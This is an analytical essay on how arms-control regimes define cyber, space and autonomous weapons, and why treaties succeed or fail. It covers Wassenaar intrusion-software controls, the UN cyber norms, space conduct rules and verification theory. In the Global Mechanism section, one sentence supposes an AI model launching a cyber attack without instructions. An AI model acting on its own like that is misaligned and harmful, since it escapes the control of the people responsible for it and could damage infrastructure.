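Wassenaar members have used numbers to narrow a broad entry before. Until 2014 they controlled drones that could fly themselves or fly beyond the operator's sight, which did not separate commercial drones from those of concern. They then limited the entry to drones that can stay in the air for more than an hour, or for between 30 minutes and an hour if they can cope with 25-knot winds. No similar number is available for code, because a program's length and price do not indicate what it can break into.

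Mulbry therefore proposes naming types of software, such as computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine. This would cover Stuxnet but not spyware that an operator installs on one phone at a time. Spyware would need its own name, and its functions overlap with those of ordinary remote-administration tools. A developer can add or remove a feature in an afternoon. Named types would work better as examples for licensing officials, like the controlled and uncontrolled items in King's slides, than as the limits of the entry.

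He would also place code written to penetrate specific networks on the "very sensitive" list, and commercial dual-use software one level below. The ranking follows Rid and McBurney's idea that the most specialised weapons are the most dangerous. That makes sense for sabotage, but a product like FinFisher's works on the phones of ordinary people in any country, so the tools that prompted the 2013 controls would get the lower rating. Members could still sell items with either rating, but they would have to tell one another when they approved a sale that another member had recently refused, and would promise "extreme vigilance" for very sensitive items.

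A stronger proposal is to borrow the presumption of denial from the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which governments rarely license the most dangerous missile exports. Mulbry would apply it to code designed to harm people or critical infrastructure directly. Few legitimate buyers need such code, so the rule would place little burden on defenders. But it would do little to stop criminals who sell ransomware anonymously, because they do not apply for licences.

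Mulbry wants to put these rules in a new treaty that would include China. Since the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation counts harmful content as a weapon, he suggests that Western governments reconsider whether software for spreading misinformation should qualify, with protection for free speech. That would bring a dispute that the 2013 definition avoided into the export lists. Russia was promoting the term "information weapon" when it joined the Wassenaar consensus on intrusion software. It could do both because the Wassenaar entry dealt only with code.

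## From limits on objects to rules on conduct

Export licences govern the sale of tools but do not restrict what a government does with its own, and United Nations negotiators have tried to fill that gap with rules on conduct. Such rules replaced an attempt to define a weapon in the talks on computer networks, while a single working group on outer space is still debating the two approaches.

### The argument for conduct rules

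The purpose test is weak because it depends on intentions, which inspectors cannot see. Conduct is often easier to observe. When Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in 2021, other countries could track the fragments. Operators notice jamming, and commercial companies follow military satellites as they approach other spacecraft.

A rule on conduct also does not need to classify equipment. In 2008 the US Navy fired a missile interceptor at a satellite, and Silverstein, Porras and Borrie (2020), in *Alternative Approaches and Indicators for the Prevention of an Arms Race*, note that only the interceptor's software had been changed. A treaty on objects would have to settle whether every interceptor of that type is an anti-satellite weapon. Under a rule against destroying satellites, the navy could keep its interceptors and would break the rule only if it used one to destroy a satellite.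 A state that destroyed a satellite by ramming it with a repair craft would break the same rule.

Michael Krepon came to this view after trying to define a space weapon himself. In Arms Control Wonk's *What is a Space Weapon?* (2010), he compared the PPWT's wording with two alternatives. Philip Baines, a Canadian diplomat, proposed a device "specially designed or modified" to injure people, irreparably damage or destroy an object, or make a place unusable. Baines believed that a satellite designed as a weapon would look like one, but Krepon expected states to quarrel over "specially designed". Theresa Hitchens, then at UNIDIR, proposed destructive systems that operate in space after a direct launch from Earth or from a parking orbit. Krepon asked whether this covered a system that disables a satellite without destroying it. He thought a broad definition would ban equipment that armed forces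 consider essential, while a narrow one would miss many potential anti-satellite weapons.

Krepon instead suggested a norm of "no harmful interference" with space objects, which the Stimson Center had proposed and the European Union had endorsed. He conceded that states would have to debate what the phrase means, but he thought this would be "far easier than trying to define a space weapon".

He did not explain why, but there are two good reasons to agree with him. The victim of interference can report what happened to its satellite, whereas negotiators have to define a weapon before anything has happened. A poor definition of interference also does less harm, because it leads states to misjudge some acts, while a poor definition of weapons could force a state to scrap its repair craft or let it lawfully build an arsenal.

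In a note added to Krepon's article, Jeffrey Lewis, the blog's founder, supported a narrower ban on testing, deploying and using weapons that destroy satellites by colliding with them. This would remove jammers and lasers from the discussion, but negotiators would still have to decide whether the ban on deployment covered missile-defence interceptors.

### Eleven norms for computer networks

The UN's work on cyber conflict began with Russia's 1998 draft resolution on information weapons. The General Assembly adopted a revised version that December without a vote, dropping the term "information weapons" and asking for views on "basic notions related to information security" instead.

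UN groups of governmental experts began discussing information security in 2004 on Russia's initiative, according to Kommersant. The first group could not agree on a report. The group that finished in 2015, which included American, Russian and Chinese experts, agreed on eleven voluntary norms, and the UN General Assembly called on all states to follow them.

Some of the norms are prohibitions. A state should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power supply, in breach of international law. It should not attack the teams that respond to computer emergencies, or knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful cyber operations. Under other norms, states should help a country under attack, protect their own infrastructure, respect human rights and encourage people to report vulnerabilities.

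If a spy, a hired tester and a saboteur all use the same exploit, only the saboteur breaks the rule on infrastructure, and nobody has to decide whether the exploit is a weapon. The rule also covers a saboteur who uses a stolen password, a case that most definitions of a cyber weapon miss. But an intruder who gains access to a power grid and waits has not yet broken the rule, because nothing has been damaged.

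The text still refers to objects and intentions. Under one norm, states should prevent the spread of "malicious" tools, but the experts did not define "malicious". Other norms apply only when a state acts "knowingly" or "intentionally", so an accuser still has to show what the other government knew or wanted. This is easier than showing what a tool is for, since the accuser can point to an actual attack, but it requires the same kind of evidence.

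The 2015 expert group had agreed on what states should refrain from doing, but the next group broke up in June 2017 without a report. Its members disagreed about how existing law applies to cyber operations, especially the law of armed conflict and a victim state's right to self-defence and countermeasures, rather than about the definition of a weapon. Cuba's expert objected that a text applying these rules to cyber operations would legitimise military action in cyberspace.

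In 2018 the Assembly created an expert group that the United States had proposed and an open-ended working group that Russia had proposed. Both reached consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the eleven norms. A second working group ended in July 2025. Its final report, also adopted by consensus, kept the norms and provided for a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which the Assembly set up late that year.

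The Global Mechanism held its first full session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, delegates discussed ransomware, attacks on infrastructure, artificial intelligence, commercial intrusion tools and disinformation. Australia and Egypt lead a thematic group on threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands lead another on helping states protect it. *Dalle regole all'azione*, in il Giornale, reported that the groups would first meet in December.

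Several delegations said AI can find vulnerabilities faster and let less capable attackers take part. The norms apply to a state that attacks a hospital, whether it uses a general-purpose AI model or a testing tool. They do not clearly cover an attack that a model began without instructions, because no state would have conducted or knowingly supported it.

States still disagree over the form of the rules, even with a permanent body in place. Russia and several other countries want new rules to be legally binding, while most Western states, led by the United States, insist on voluntary ones, Kommersant reports. The Russian delegate, Alexander Radovitsky, said the greatest danger was the use of information technology to undermine states' sovereignty and interfere in their internal affairs. Russia is still concerned about content, although the term "information weapon" has fallen out of use.

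States have also restricted who may attend. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026) report in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* that 92 non-governmental organisations applied and objecting states blocked 50 of them. Russia objected to 43. A single state can block an applicant without giving a reason. Kommersant reports that European countries rejected some Russian applicants, and that Moscow accused the groups it had blocked of political bias. The exclusions weaken the premise that others can observe a state's conduct, because security companies often discover attacks before governments do. Without these companies, states will find it harder to establish who has broken a norm.

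### Responsible behaviour in space

Silverstein and colleagues trace the division over space to 1981, when the General Assembly received two rival proposals. Western countries and their supporters wanted to prohibit anti-satellite systems, which threaten objects in space, while the Eastern European group wanted to prohibit stationing weapons there. Western governments later argued that existing law was largely sufficient and needed only voluntary confidence-building measures to supplement it. The European Union revised its draft code of conduct along these lines in 2014, but the code lost momentum.

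Britain revived the approach with resolution 75/36, which the Assembly adopted in December 2020. The resolution encouraged governments to describe which actions in space they considered responsible, irresponsible or threatening, without asking them to define a space weapon.

A working group open to all UN members met in 2022 and 2023 to turn the answers into recommendations. According to Project Ploughshares' *The Open-Ended Working Group on Reducing Space Threats*, its sessions covered existing law, then threats, then possible norms and how these might contribute to a treaty. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. By August 2026, 38 states had made this commitment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns of rising threats in space, calls for urgent actions*.

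The working group ended without an agreed report. The British delegate attributed this to Russia, according to the United Nations meeting record *First Committee Told Certain States Declaring Outer Space 'a War-Fighting Domain'*.

Britain and Russia then proposed separate successors. The United Nations' *Consensus Scuttled in First Committee over Two Competing Draft Resolutions* gives the votes from autumn 2023. The British text, on responsible behaviour, passed by 166 votes to 9 with 5 abstentions. The Russian text, on the elements of a binding treaty, passed by 122 to 49 with 7 abstentions. The UN has 193 members, so at least 95 of them voted for both and evidently did not see conduct rules and a treaty as alternatives.

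The Assembly later replaced the two groups with one (WFUNA, *WIMUNNY26 GA1Uni Study Guide*, 2025). UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists sessions for the new group up to 2028. The group spent its first session, in April 2025, arguing about its agenda and the participation of outside organisations. In July 2025 it agreed to work on two tracks, one for possible legal obligations and the other for voluntary measures. Samson and West note in *Space Security in Geneva* (2025) that many subjects appear on both tracks, including the use of force and the intentional destruction of satellites. They see a risk of duplication, but think the arrangement keeps both camps talking and might eventually link their proposals.

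The third session, in July 2026, dealt with specific acts. *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (Reitmann, 2026) lists the session's main subjects as destructive activities, close approaches, self-restraint and the protection of civilian services. Canada and Pakistan presented working papers at a side event organised by VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna. According to the centre's account, *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (VCDNP, 2026), the papers helped move the group from general reflections towards possible outcomes.

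The fourth session, in November, met after the United States had acknowledged having weapons in orbit. Tehran Times' *Iran, China, Russia, Belarus and Cuba condemn any move to weaponize outer* reports a joint statement that Iran's delegate read out on 24 November. The five countries called the American acknowledgement a dangerous step and asked for negotiations on a verifiable, binding ban, with the 2014 PPWT as one starting point. They accepted that transparency measures have value but said these cannot replace legal commitments.

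### The new terms need definitions too

The term "harmful interference" leaves unclear whether dazzling a camera for a few seconds is harmful, and "irresponsible" is vaguer still. In August 2026 the European Union offered a test, summarised by The Brussels Times, under which jamming, cyber attacks and directed-energy weapons such as lasers are irresponsible when they jeopardise the security of people, goods or services on Earth or in space. By this standard, jamming the navigation signals that airliners use is irresponsible. Jamming a purely military satellite may not be, although its owner would certainly call it harmful.

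Negotiators face the same difficulty with "critical infrastructure". At the Global Mechanism's July session, delegations counted health care, energy, telecommunications, finance, water and public administration as critical, and raised concerns about undersea cables, satellites and data centres. Under the UN texts, each state decides which of its own systems are critical, so a government that wants protection has good reason to list many.

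The Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) suggests that states use the existing UN register of space objects to designate the satellites on which civilian and humanitarian services depend. An attacker could then no longer claim ignorance. But many satellites serve both civilian and military customers, and the register would contain only the owner's description of each. The dual-use problem therefore returns, but the stakes are lower because an exaggerated entry would give a satellite protection it does not deserve and would not conceal a weapon banned by treaty.

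Even a numerical rule may lead to disputes over facts. The two estimates of how close Cosmos 2612 came to ICEYE-X36 were about 540 metres and 26 metres. If a rule had required 100 metres of separation, Russia would have complied with it by the first estimate and broken it by the second. Negotiators would have to choose a method of measurement as well as a distance, as the drafters of the INF Treaty did for missile range.

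These examples show that conduct rules need definitions. Krepon never denied this; he claimed only that states could agree on them more easily. The record supports his claim for acts with an obvious result, such as blowing up a satellite. The support is weaker for interference that stops short of destruction, since the working group of 2022 and 2023 could not agree on a report.

### Arsenals and rehearsals

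Conduct rules also do not limit which weapons states may possess. The American test pledge did not prevent the United States from putting weapons in orbit. In the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026), Liang cites General Schiess's remark that these weapons can defend American forces against "space-enabled attacks" and infers that the Pentagon might use them to disable foreign satellites that support military operations. The pledge covers only tests in which ground-launched missiles destroy their targets, so it does not apply to weapons that work in other ways.

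Pakistan's delegate said in 2023 that regulating behaviour while ignoring capabilities was a tenuous approach that risked the weaponisation of space, according to the United Nations' *Outer Space Becoming Contested Domain for Supremacy with Space-Based Communications, Intelligence Assets*. Such rules may also favour states that already have the weapons. Silverstein and colleagues count at least four countries that have demonstrated ground-launched anti-satellite weapons. If everyone stopped testing, those countries would keep what they had learned, and others would find it harder to catch up. China and Russia, which have both carried out destructive tests, nevertheless voted against the General Assembly's December 2022 resolution on a test moratorium.

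A rule on close approaches would leave a similar gap. The Secure World Foundation suggests that states refrain from uncoordinated approaches made without the other operator's consent. Cosmos 2612's approach to ICEYE-X36 would probably break such a rule. But a country could rehearse an attack using only its own satellites and still comply, because it would need no one else's consent. In March 2025 an American general described Chinese satellites as "practicing dogfighting", and in September 2026 US Space Command held its first live exercise of coordinated manoeuvres in orbit.

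Supporters of conduct rules can reply that a test ban does restrain arsenals somewhat, because commanders hesitate to rely on untested weapons. This argument holds for a new type of anti-satellite missile but is less convincing for a missile-defence interceptor, which its owner can test against missiles instead. Their better reply is that limits on equipment have not reduced arsenals in space either, because states have not agreed on any beyond the ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit. The objection therefore shows that conduct rules cannot reduce arsenals, but not that states should refuse them. Pakistan itself asked for attention to both behaviour and capabilities.

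### Subjective rules, or no treaty

Russia and China regard "responsible behaviour" as a subjective standard. Samson and West report that China said at the July 2025 session that the group should ask whether an act is legal. Russia objected to discussing how existing terms apply, such as "due regard" for other states in the Outer Space Treaty, and called such interpretation an unacceptable revision of the law. Britain, Austria and the Netherlands answered that states cannot apply a law without interpreting it, and that shared interpretations would reduce the risk of miscalculation in orbit.

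The concern about subjectivity is reasonable, since a powerful group of states could call whatever its rivals do irresponsible. But a list of specific acts largely removes the problem, because states can see that a missile has hit a satellite without judging whether the act was responsible. Legal wording can be subjective too. "Due regard" is as open to interpretation as "responsible", and the PPWT defines force by what an action was "intended" to do.

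Part of this dispute comes from confusing whether a rule covers objects or conduct with whether it is voluntary or binding. All four combinations exist, at least as drafts.

| | Covers objects | Covers conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Wassenaar control lists; pledge not to be first to place weapons in space | Eleven cyber norms; pledge on destructive anti-satellite tests; Pall Mall code for states |
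| Binding | PPWT's ban on placing weapons in orbit (draft) | UN Charter's limits on force; PPWT's ban on force against satellites (draft) |

Russia and China can therefore accept conduct rules in a treaty, and have written such a treaty. They have also promoted a voluntary pledge not to be the first to place weapons of any kind in space, which the five countries recommended again in November 2026. That pledge depends on the undefined word "weapon", so it has the same fault that they find in "responsible behaviour". The American announcement has weakened it further, because any state that now puts a weapon into orbit can say it was not the first.

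Supporters of voluntary rules do not generally reject a treaty. In the United Nations' *Speakers Renew Calls for Treaty to Prevent Arms Race in Space*, from 2022, the Dutch delegate proposed starting with responsible behaviour while keeping a binding agreement possible. The Czech delegate warned in 2023 that a treaty negotiated too early would be "a snapshot frozen in time". India preferred a binding agreement, and it has reason to be impatient, because the EU spent years on a voluntary code that failed, and states that have a voluntary rule may lose interest in a binding one.

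### Broken norms

The cyber norms have the longest record, and it is poor. NotPetya spread two years after the experts agreed on them. In February 2022, an attack on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network cut off tens of thousands of customers across Europe and disrupted wind farms in Germany. TechRadar's *US Army confirms it has 'space control weapons' active in orbit* attributes the attack to Russian hackers, and Western governments blamed the Russian state.

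It is hard to say whether the Viasat attack broke the norm on infrastructure, because the norm covers damage that violates international law and Ukraine's armed forces used the network. Russia and Iran argued in 2025 that commercial satellites supporting military operations can be legitimate targets, which few states dispute. Britain, Austria, Canada and the International Committee of the Red Cross replied that an attacker must still distinguish civilians from soldiers, take precautions and avoid disproportionate harm. Whether the attack broke the norm therefore depends on the law of armed conflict, on which the expert group had failed to agree in 2017. Russia has since suggested that international law applies in outer space only in peacetime, which is hard to reconcile with its own argument because "legitimate target" is a concept from the law of war.

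Governments also neglect the norm against letting others misuse their territory. CircleID's 2026 opinion article *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* estimates that fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos have taken $75 billion from victims since 2020, while local authorities apparently let them operate. The article calls the norm a legal obligation that nobody has ever applied. But the 2015 text presents it as voluntary, and some governments doubt that it is legally binding.

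States break treaties too, and the United States for years accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty. A norm still gives a victim an agreed standard to cite, and the accused government has to deny the act or justify it. But the INF Treaty had inspectors and a dispute procedure, and the cyber norms have neither. Making the norms binding, as Russia proposes, would not fill that gap unless the parties also agreed on how to establish who had carried out an attack.

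## Did the missing definition block the treaties?

Governments turned to rules of conduct partly because they could not agree on what a weapon is. But that disagreement may not have stopped the treaties. A government that dislikes a treaty for other reasons can publicly object to its wording, and one that wants a treaty may sign it even if the text is vague.

### Ford's argument

Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state in the first Trump administration, makes the fullest case for blaming the missing definition. In *Arms Control in Outer Space* (2020), he calls it "all but impossible" to define a space weapon well, and argues that every attempt will be damagingly broad, dangerously narrow, or both. He counts anything that can manoeuvre in orbit as a potential weapon, because objects there move so fast that a slight bump can wreck a satellite. He also counts radio transmitters. Ford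 compares a ban on space weapons to a ban on "hand weapons", since the fingers that use tools can also make a fist.

His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A ban on space weapons works only if its wording covers the weapons that the parties fear and spares the equipment that they need.
2. Anything that can manoeuvre in orbit can disable a satellite, and so can many missiles, lasers and transmitters on the ground.
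3. Wording that covers everything with this ability will ban equipment that civilians need.
4. Any narrower wording will leave out objects that can do the same damage.

Therefore no wording is good enough, and no ban on space weapons can work.

Ford leaves his opening requirement implicit, but his conclusion depends on how strict it is. No arms treaty would meet a requirement of perfect coverage. The INF Treaty did not ban missiles with a range of 499 kilometres, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allows a waterworks to keep enough chlorine to poison a town. Parties accept such gaps when the equipment that stays lawful does not frighten them much. Ford therefore has to show that the gaps in a space treaty would be intolerable. That depends on how many civilian spacecraft a state could convert into weapons and how quickly, and he estimates neither.

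Ford's own paper contains a case that a definition handles well. He writes that in October 2017 the Russian satellite Cosmos 2521 released an object at about 250 kilometres an hour, which he considers inconsistent with any device except an anti-satellite weapon. He adds that placing such a weapon in orbit would clearly violate the PPWT, the treaty that Russia was promoting. He could not say so if the PPWT's definition were useless. Ford could reply that this evidence came only after the launch, but that is a point about verification, which he treats as a separate objection.

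Even if a ban could not work, that would not explain why governments refused one. When the United States analysed the PPWT in 2008, it raised no specific objection to the definition of a weapon.

### Treaties that left the term undefined

The Outer Space Treaty bars nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit but defines neither term. It does not refer to a United Nations commission's 1948 description of weapons of mass destruction, which covered atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable effect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which almost every state has joined, does not define a nuclear weapon either.

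The parties could tolerate the missing definition because they agreed on the central cases. Nobody needed a nuclear warhead in orbit for a civilian purpose such as weather forecasting. American intelligence analysts judged in a 1966 report that the Soviet Union would find it extremely difficult to hide a programme to station bombs in orbit. The United States was therefore content to rely on its own surveillance, and the treaty set up no inspections of satellites.

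The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a dual-use problem, since engineers in the 1960s hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. The drafters avoided it by covering "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", so the owner's purpose made no difference. India, which never joined the treaty, called its 1974 test a peaceful explosion, but that label would not have excused a party.

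Civilian reactors and enrichment plants caused more trouble because they can produce material for bombs. The treaty lets states run them but requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency uses measured quantities, such as eight kilograms of plutonium, which it assumes could be enough to make a bomb. Negotiators thus left the weapon undefined and put the precise measurements into the rules for the material used to make it.

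David Koplow, a law professor at Georgetown University, gives a less flattering explanation for the Outer Space Treaty's success. In *Deterrence as the MacGuffin*, he finds it hard to avoid the "cynical conclusion" that the leading powers banned only what they could not do or had no interest in doing. If he is right, the vague wording did no harm because nobody wanted to exploit it.

These treaties show that a ban does not always need a definition. They are weaker evidence against Ford's argument, because most equipment in orbit falls in the disputed area between a weapon and a tool. Parties to a treaty that banned "weapons in space" without defining them would argue about repair craft from the start. Agreeing on wording does not guarantee a treaty either, since states at the Geneva talks have agreed on a description of autonomous weapons but have not agreed to negotiate a treaty on them.

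### Verification and the secrets it exposes

A rival explanation is that states could agree on the terms of a ban but could not safely check compliance. In 1955 the United States proposed Open Skies, under which the two superpowers would show each other their military installations. *"Astropolitics" and weaponisation of space* (Ancona, 2025) attributes the Soviet refusal to fear that the Americans would use the information to choose targets, a concern unrelated to how a weapon was defined.

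*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) develops this worry into a general theory. It models two states, one that might build new weapons and one that monitors it. Monitoring must reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state gains a military advantage and exploits it. The states cannot reach a deal if no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

They first ask when a state can rely on its own intelligence, without inspections. In simplified notation, the other state will keep its promise not to arm if

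δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, G is the gain from success compared with being caught and punished, k is the cost of trying, and δ is the weight that states give to the next period. The left side is the expected loss from cheating. S is what the deal saves both states by avoiding an arms race, and the watching state could offer all of it as a reward for compliance. A state that cheats loses that reward if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons then become obvious, or if it fails and the other side detects it, which happens with probability τ.

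Suppose that λ is 0.1, G is 50, k is 1, S is 10, and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore. The temptation is 4 and the expected loss is 1 + 9τ, so the watching state needs at least a one-in-three chance of detecting a failed attempt. If the deal saves only 5 instead of 10, the chance must be nearly four in five. Inspections raise τ, but they may also show the inspecting state how to win a war, so the formula for a deal with inspections has to include that risk.

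Some treaties succeeded when the monitoring changed. In the first round of INF Treaty talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later concluded that they could not accept them at their own sites either. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both governments accepted the risk. Negotiators argued about inspections until the last stage of the talks, after they had settled which missiles to limit.

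The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 also fit the theory. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could check the limits and nobody had to admit inspectors. Governments reached no such agreement on aircraft or armies, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections because its military stocks had fallen dangerously low, and an inspector's report might have shown France that the British promise to defend it was worth little.

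Coe and Vaynman do find a case where dual use made limits harder to agree. Between the wars, the United States ruled out limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where the civilian aircraft industry ended and military use began. But they point out that governments could have chosen an over-inclusive rule, such as a ban on all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could have checked compliance easily, and the obstacle would have been the loss to the civilian economy. On this view, over-inclusiveness is a drawback that parties may weigh against a treaty's benefits, whereas Ford treats it as disqualifying.

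The theory applies even more strongly to computer networks. Once an inspector reveals the flaw that an attack program exploits, the software's supplier can repair it, so inspection could make a state's arsenal useless.

### Hard to distinguish, and used everywhere

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) combines the definition problem with the secrecy problem. It considers how easily an observer can tell a technology's military version from its civilian one, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. States need closer inspection when the two versions look alike, and that inspection exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

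They classified 24 military technologies, some of which moved from one group to another over time, and so obtained 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970; states reached agreements | 16 cases, including warships and artillery; many agreements, with few or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology; some agreements, often narrow or with close inspection | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, drones and satellites since 1970; almost no agreements |

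Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand group a "dead zone". The only agreement in it is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. Satellites entered the group around 1970. Until then they did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for. By the 1980s armies and shipping companies relied on satellites, and spacecraft that could dock with them had made their purposes harder to judge.

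American officials acknowledged in 1978 that a ban on anti-satellite weapons would be extremely hard to verify because so many space systems built for other purposes could serve as weapons. The Reagan administration gave the same reason in its 1984 report to Congress and added that inspections could create an unacceptable risk by revealing information about American space systems. Talks failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, although the American and Soviet governments agreed on intrusive missile inspections in the 1980s.

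Ford is right that civilian and military spacecraft are hard to define because they are hard to tell apart. Civilian and military uranium enrichment plants are also hard to tell apart, but states controlled them because inspectors who visit one learn little about the rest of a country's forces. The difficulty of telling civilian from military technology blocked treaties only when inspection also exposed too much.

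The pattern is somewhat weakened because the classification involves judgement. Vaynman and Volpe describe chemical and biological agents in similar terms, as specialised weapons with related civilian technologies throughout the economy. Yet they class chemical technology as having few uses, because of its narrow military role, and biotechnology since 1953 as having many. Moving chemical technology to the second group would put one of the best-inspected treaties in the dead zone, which has only five cases, so that one change would matter.

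Vaynman also wrote the 2019 article with Coe, but the two works differ on why the superpowers, which failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, had limited their missiles by 1972. Neither credits a better definition. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit the use of underground silos, which let analysts tell missiles from space rockets, since the rockets still stood on launch pads.

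Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to fall into the dead zone, because the difference between a military and a civilian system may lie deep in its code and both armies and businesses will use the technology widely. They suggest that states manage behaviour instead, but accept that states could then respond only after the damage is done.

### Interest and freedom of action

All these explanations assume that governments would sign if the technical problems went away. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* disputes this, arguing that both sides have to be open to an agreement in principle before anyone can work out how to enforce it. The article doubts that they are today.

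The American record supports this view. Koplow writes that administrations of both parties have treated arms control in space as a non-starter, even in modest and partial forms, while negotiating a series of nuclear treaties. He overstates this, since the Carter administration opened talks in 1978. But thirty years later, the American analysis of the PPWT concluded that new limits on space systems were not in the country's interest, and better wording would not remove that objection.

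Ford says Russia and China shaped the PPWT to stop the weapons they fear the United States might put in orbit while keeping their own ground-based missiles, lasers and jammers. In July 2020 the commander of Russia's aerospace forces said the S-500, a ground-based missile defence system that the PPWT would not restrict, would in future be able to destroy satellites in low orbit. Ford also accuses the Soviet Union of secretly developing its own space shuttle while it tried to restrict the American one.

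The best evidence that national interests, rather than the missing definition, blocked the treaties is a ban that both superpowers once accepted. Article V of the ABM Treaty prohibited developing, testing or deploying space-based components of a missile defence. It identified the banned weapons by function and location, so it needed no general definition of a space weapon. The Soviet Union invoked it against Reagan's missile defence programme in the 1980s. The United States left the treaty in 2002 and now plans to put interceptors in orbit for Golden Dome, which Article V would have prohibited.

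But self-interest does not make treaties impossible. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, and that supporters of the ABM Treaty used it to pursue disarmament, stability and advantage. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) argues that Russia and China reject stability as the United States defines it, and that these opposing goals make meaningful arms control impossible. This argument is too strong, because the Soviet Union also wanted to change the world order and still signed the ABM and INF treaties.

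Explaining a failed negotiation by a government's interests has a weakness, too. Somebody can always say that one side did not really want a deal, but the claim means little without evidence of what that government would have done if the technical objections had gone away.

### The case that treaties are feasible

Koplow thinks arms control should be easier and more useful in space than it has been for nuclear weapons. The United States depends on satellites more than its rivals do, so a threat to retaliate against their satellites deters them less. This dependence gives the United States a reason to want limits, but it also gives Russia and China a reason to keep the weapons that threaten American satellites unless they receive something in return.

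Supporters of a cyberwar convention concede that governments could hardly agree on what a cyber weapon is before somebody uses it. They therefore propose to restrict use, for example by banning first use or attacks on certain targets. They define cyber warfare as an act that a state carries out or directs, using a cyber weapon, with the intent to cause serious harm to people or to another state's vital systems. This definition excludes spying and ordinary crime.

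The parties would then have to establish who carried out an attack, rather than count arsenals. Supporters propose a joint body to do this, modelled on the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is to have 337 facilities and share its analysis with all members. States that cannot investigate attacks themselves would gain from joining, and a finding by an international body would be more credible than an accusation by one government.

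The comparison has limits. The test-ban treaty has not entered into force, and an underground explosion sends out seismic waves that the testing country cannot disguise as another country's, but an intruder can route a cyber attack through computers in a third country. The proposal also leaves open when a cyber attack counts as an armed attack, the kind of question that helped to break up the UN expert group in 2017. Its supporters reply that having a clear line matters more than where it is drawn. They suspect that the main barrier is opposition from powerful states, mostly Western, that want to keep their advantage.

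### What would separate the explanations

The record is hard to interpret because the obstacles usually occur together. The Soviet draft of 1983 covered ground-based weapons but also restricted crewed spacecraft, and the United States objected to the Soviet proposals of those years on verification grounds. It is unclear from those objections whether the United States would have accepted a ban it could verify.

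A better test is a proposal with clear wording and easy verification, and the moratorium on destructive anti-satellite tests comes close. China and Russia voted against it in December 2022, and their interests explain those votes better than a missing definition or a fear of inspectors does.

The corresponding test for the United States would be a ban on interceptors in orbit, worded like Article V of the ABM Treaty, with Russia and China offering to give up their ground-launched anti-satellite missiles in exchange. Washington has announced what its interceptors are for, and a network of thousands would be hard to hide. If it refused to discuss the offer, the best explanation would be its interest in keeping the interceptors. If it agreed in principle and the talks then collapsed over access to satellites or factories, Coe and Vaynman's explanation would fit better, and so would Vaynman and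 Volpe's if the problem was that civilian satellites looked the same as interceptors. Ford's explanation would fit only if the parties had settled inspections and were ready to give up the weapons, but still could not agree on which objects the ban's wording covered.

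## Defining an autonomous weapon

Since 2014 governments have also discussed weapons that choose their own targets, and in this case they have agreed on a description. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 agreement that includes the protocol on blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 an expert group led by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch drafted elements of a possible new agreement, beginning with a description of a "lethal autonomous weapon system".

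The description concerns what a weapon does, not what it looks like. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that a person may make every targeting decision for a remotely operated drone, and that some autonomous weapons do not use artificial intelligence.

### The two texts

The expert group provisionally agreed on the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) in December 2025 and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The table compares the main sentence and its notes. The final wording of the sentence comes from EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), and the notes come from statements that delegates and the chair made during the last session.

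| Element | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" | "combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" |
| Functions | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| Deadly effect | Only in the name | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
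| Human role | "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | "without intervention by a human being operating the system" |
| People set the type of target | System still covered | System still covered |
| People choose the specific target or group of targets | Not addressed | System not covered |
| Use that kills nobody | System still covered | System still covered |

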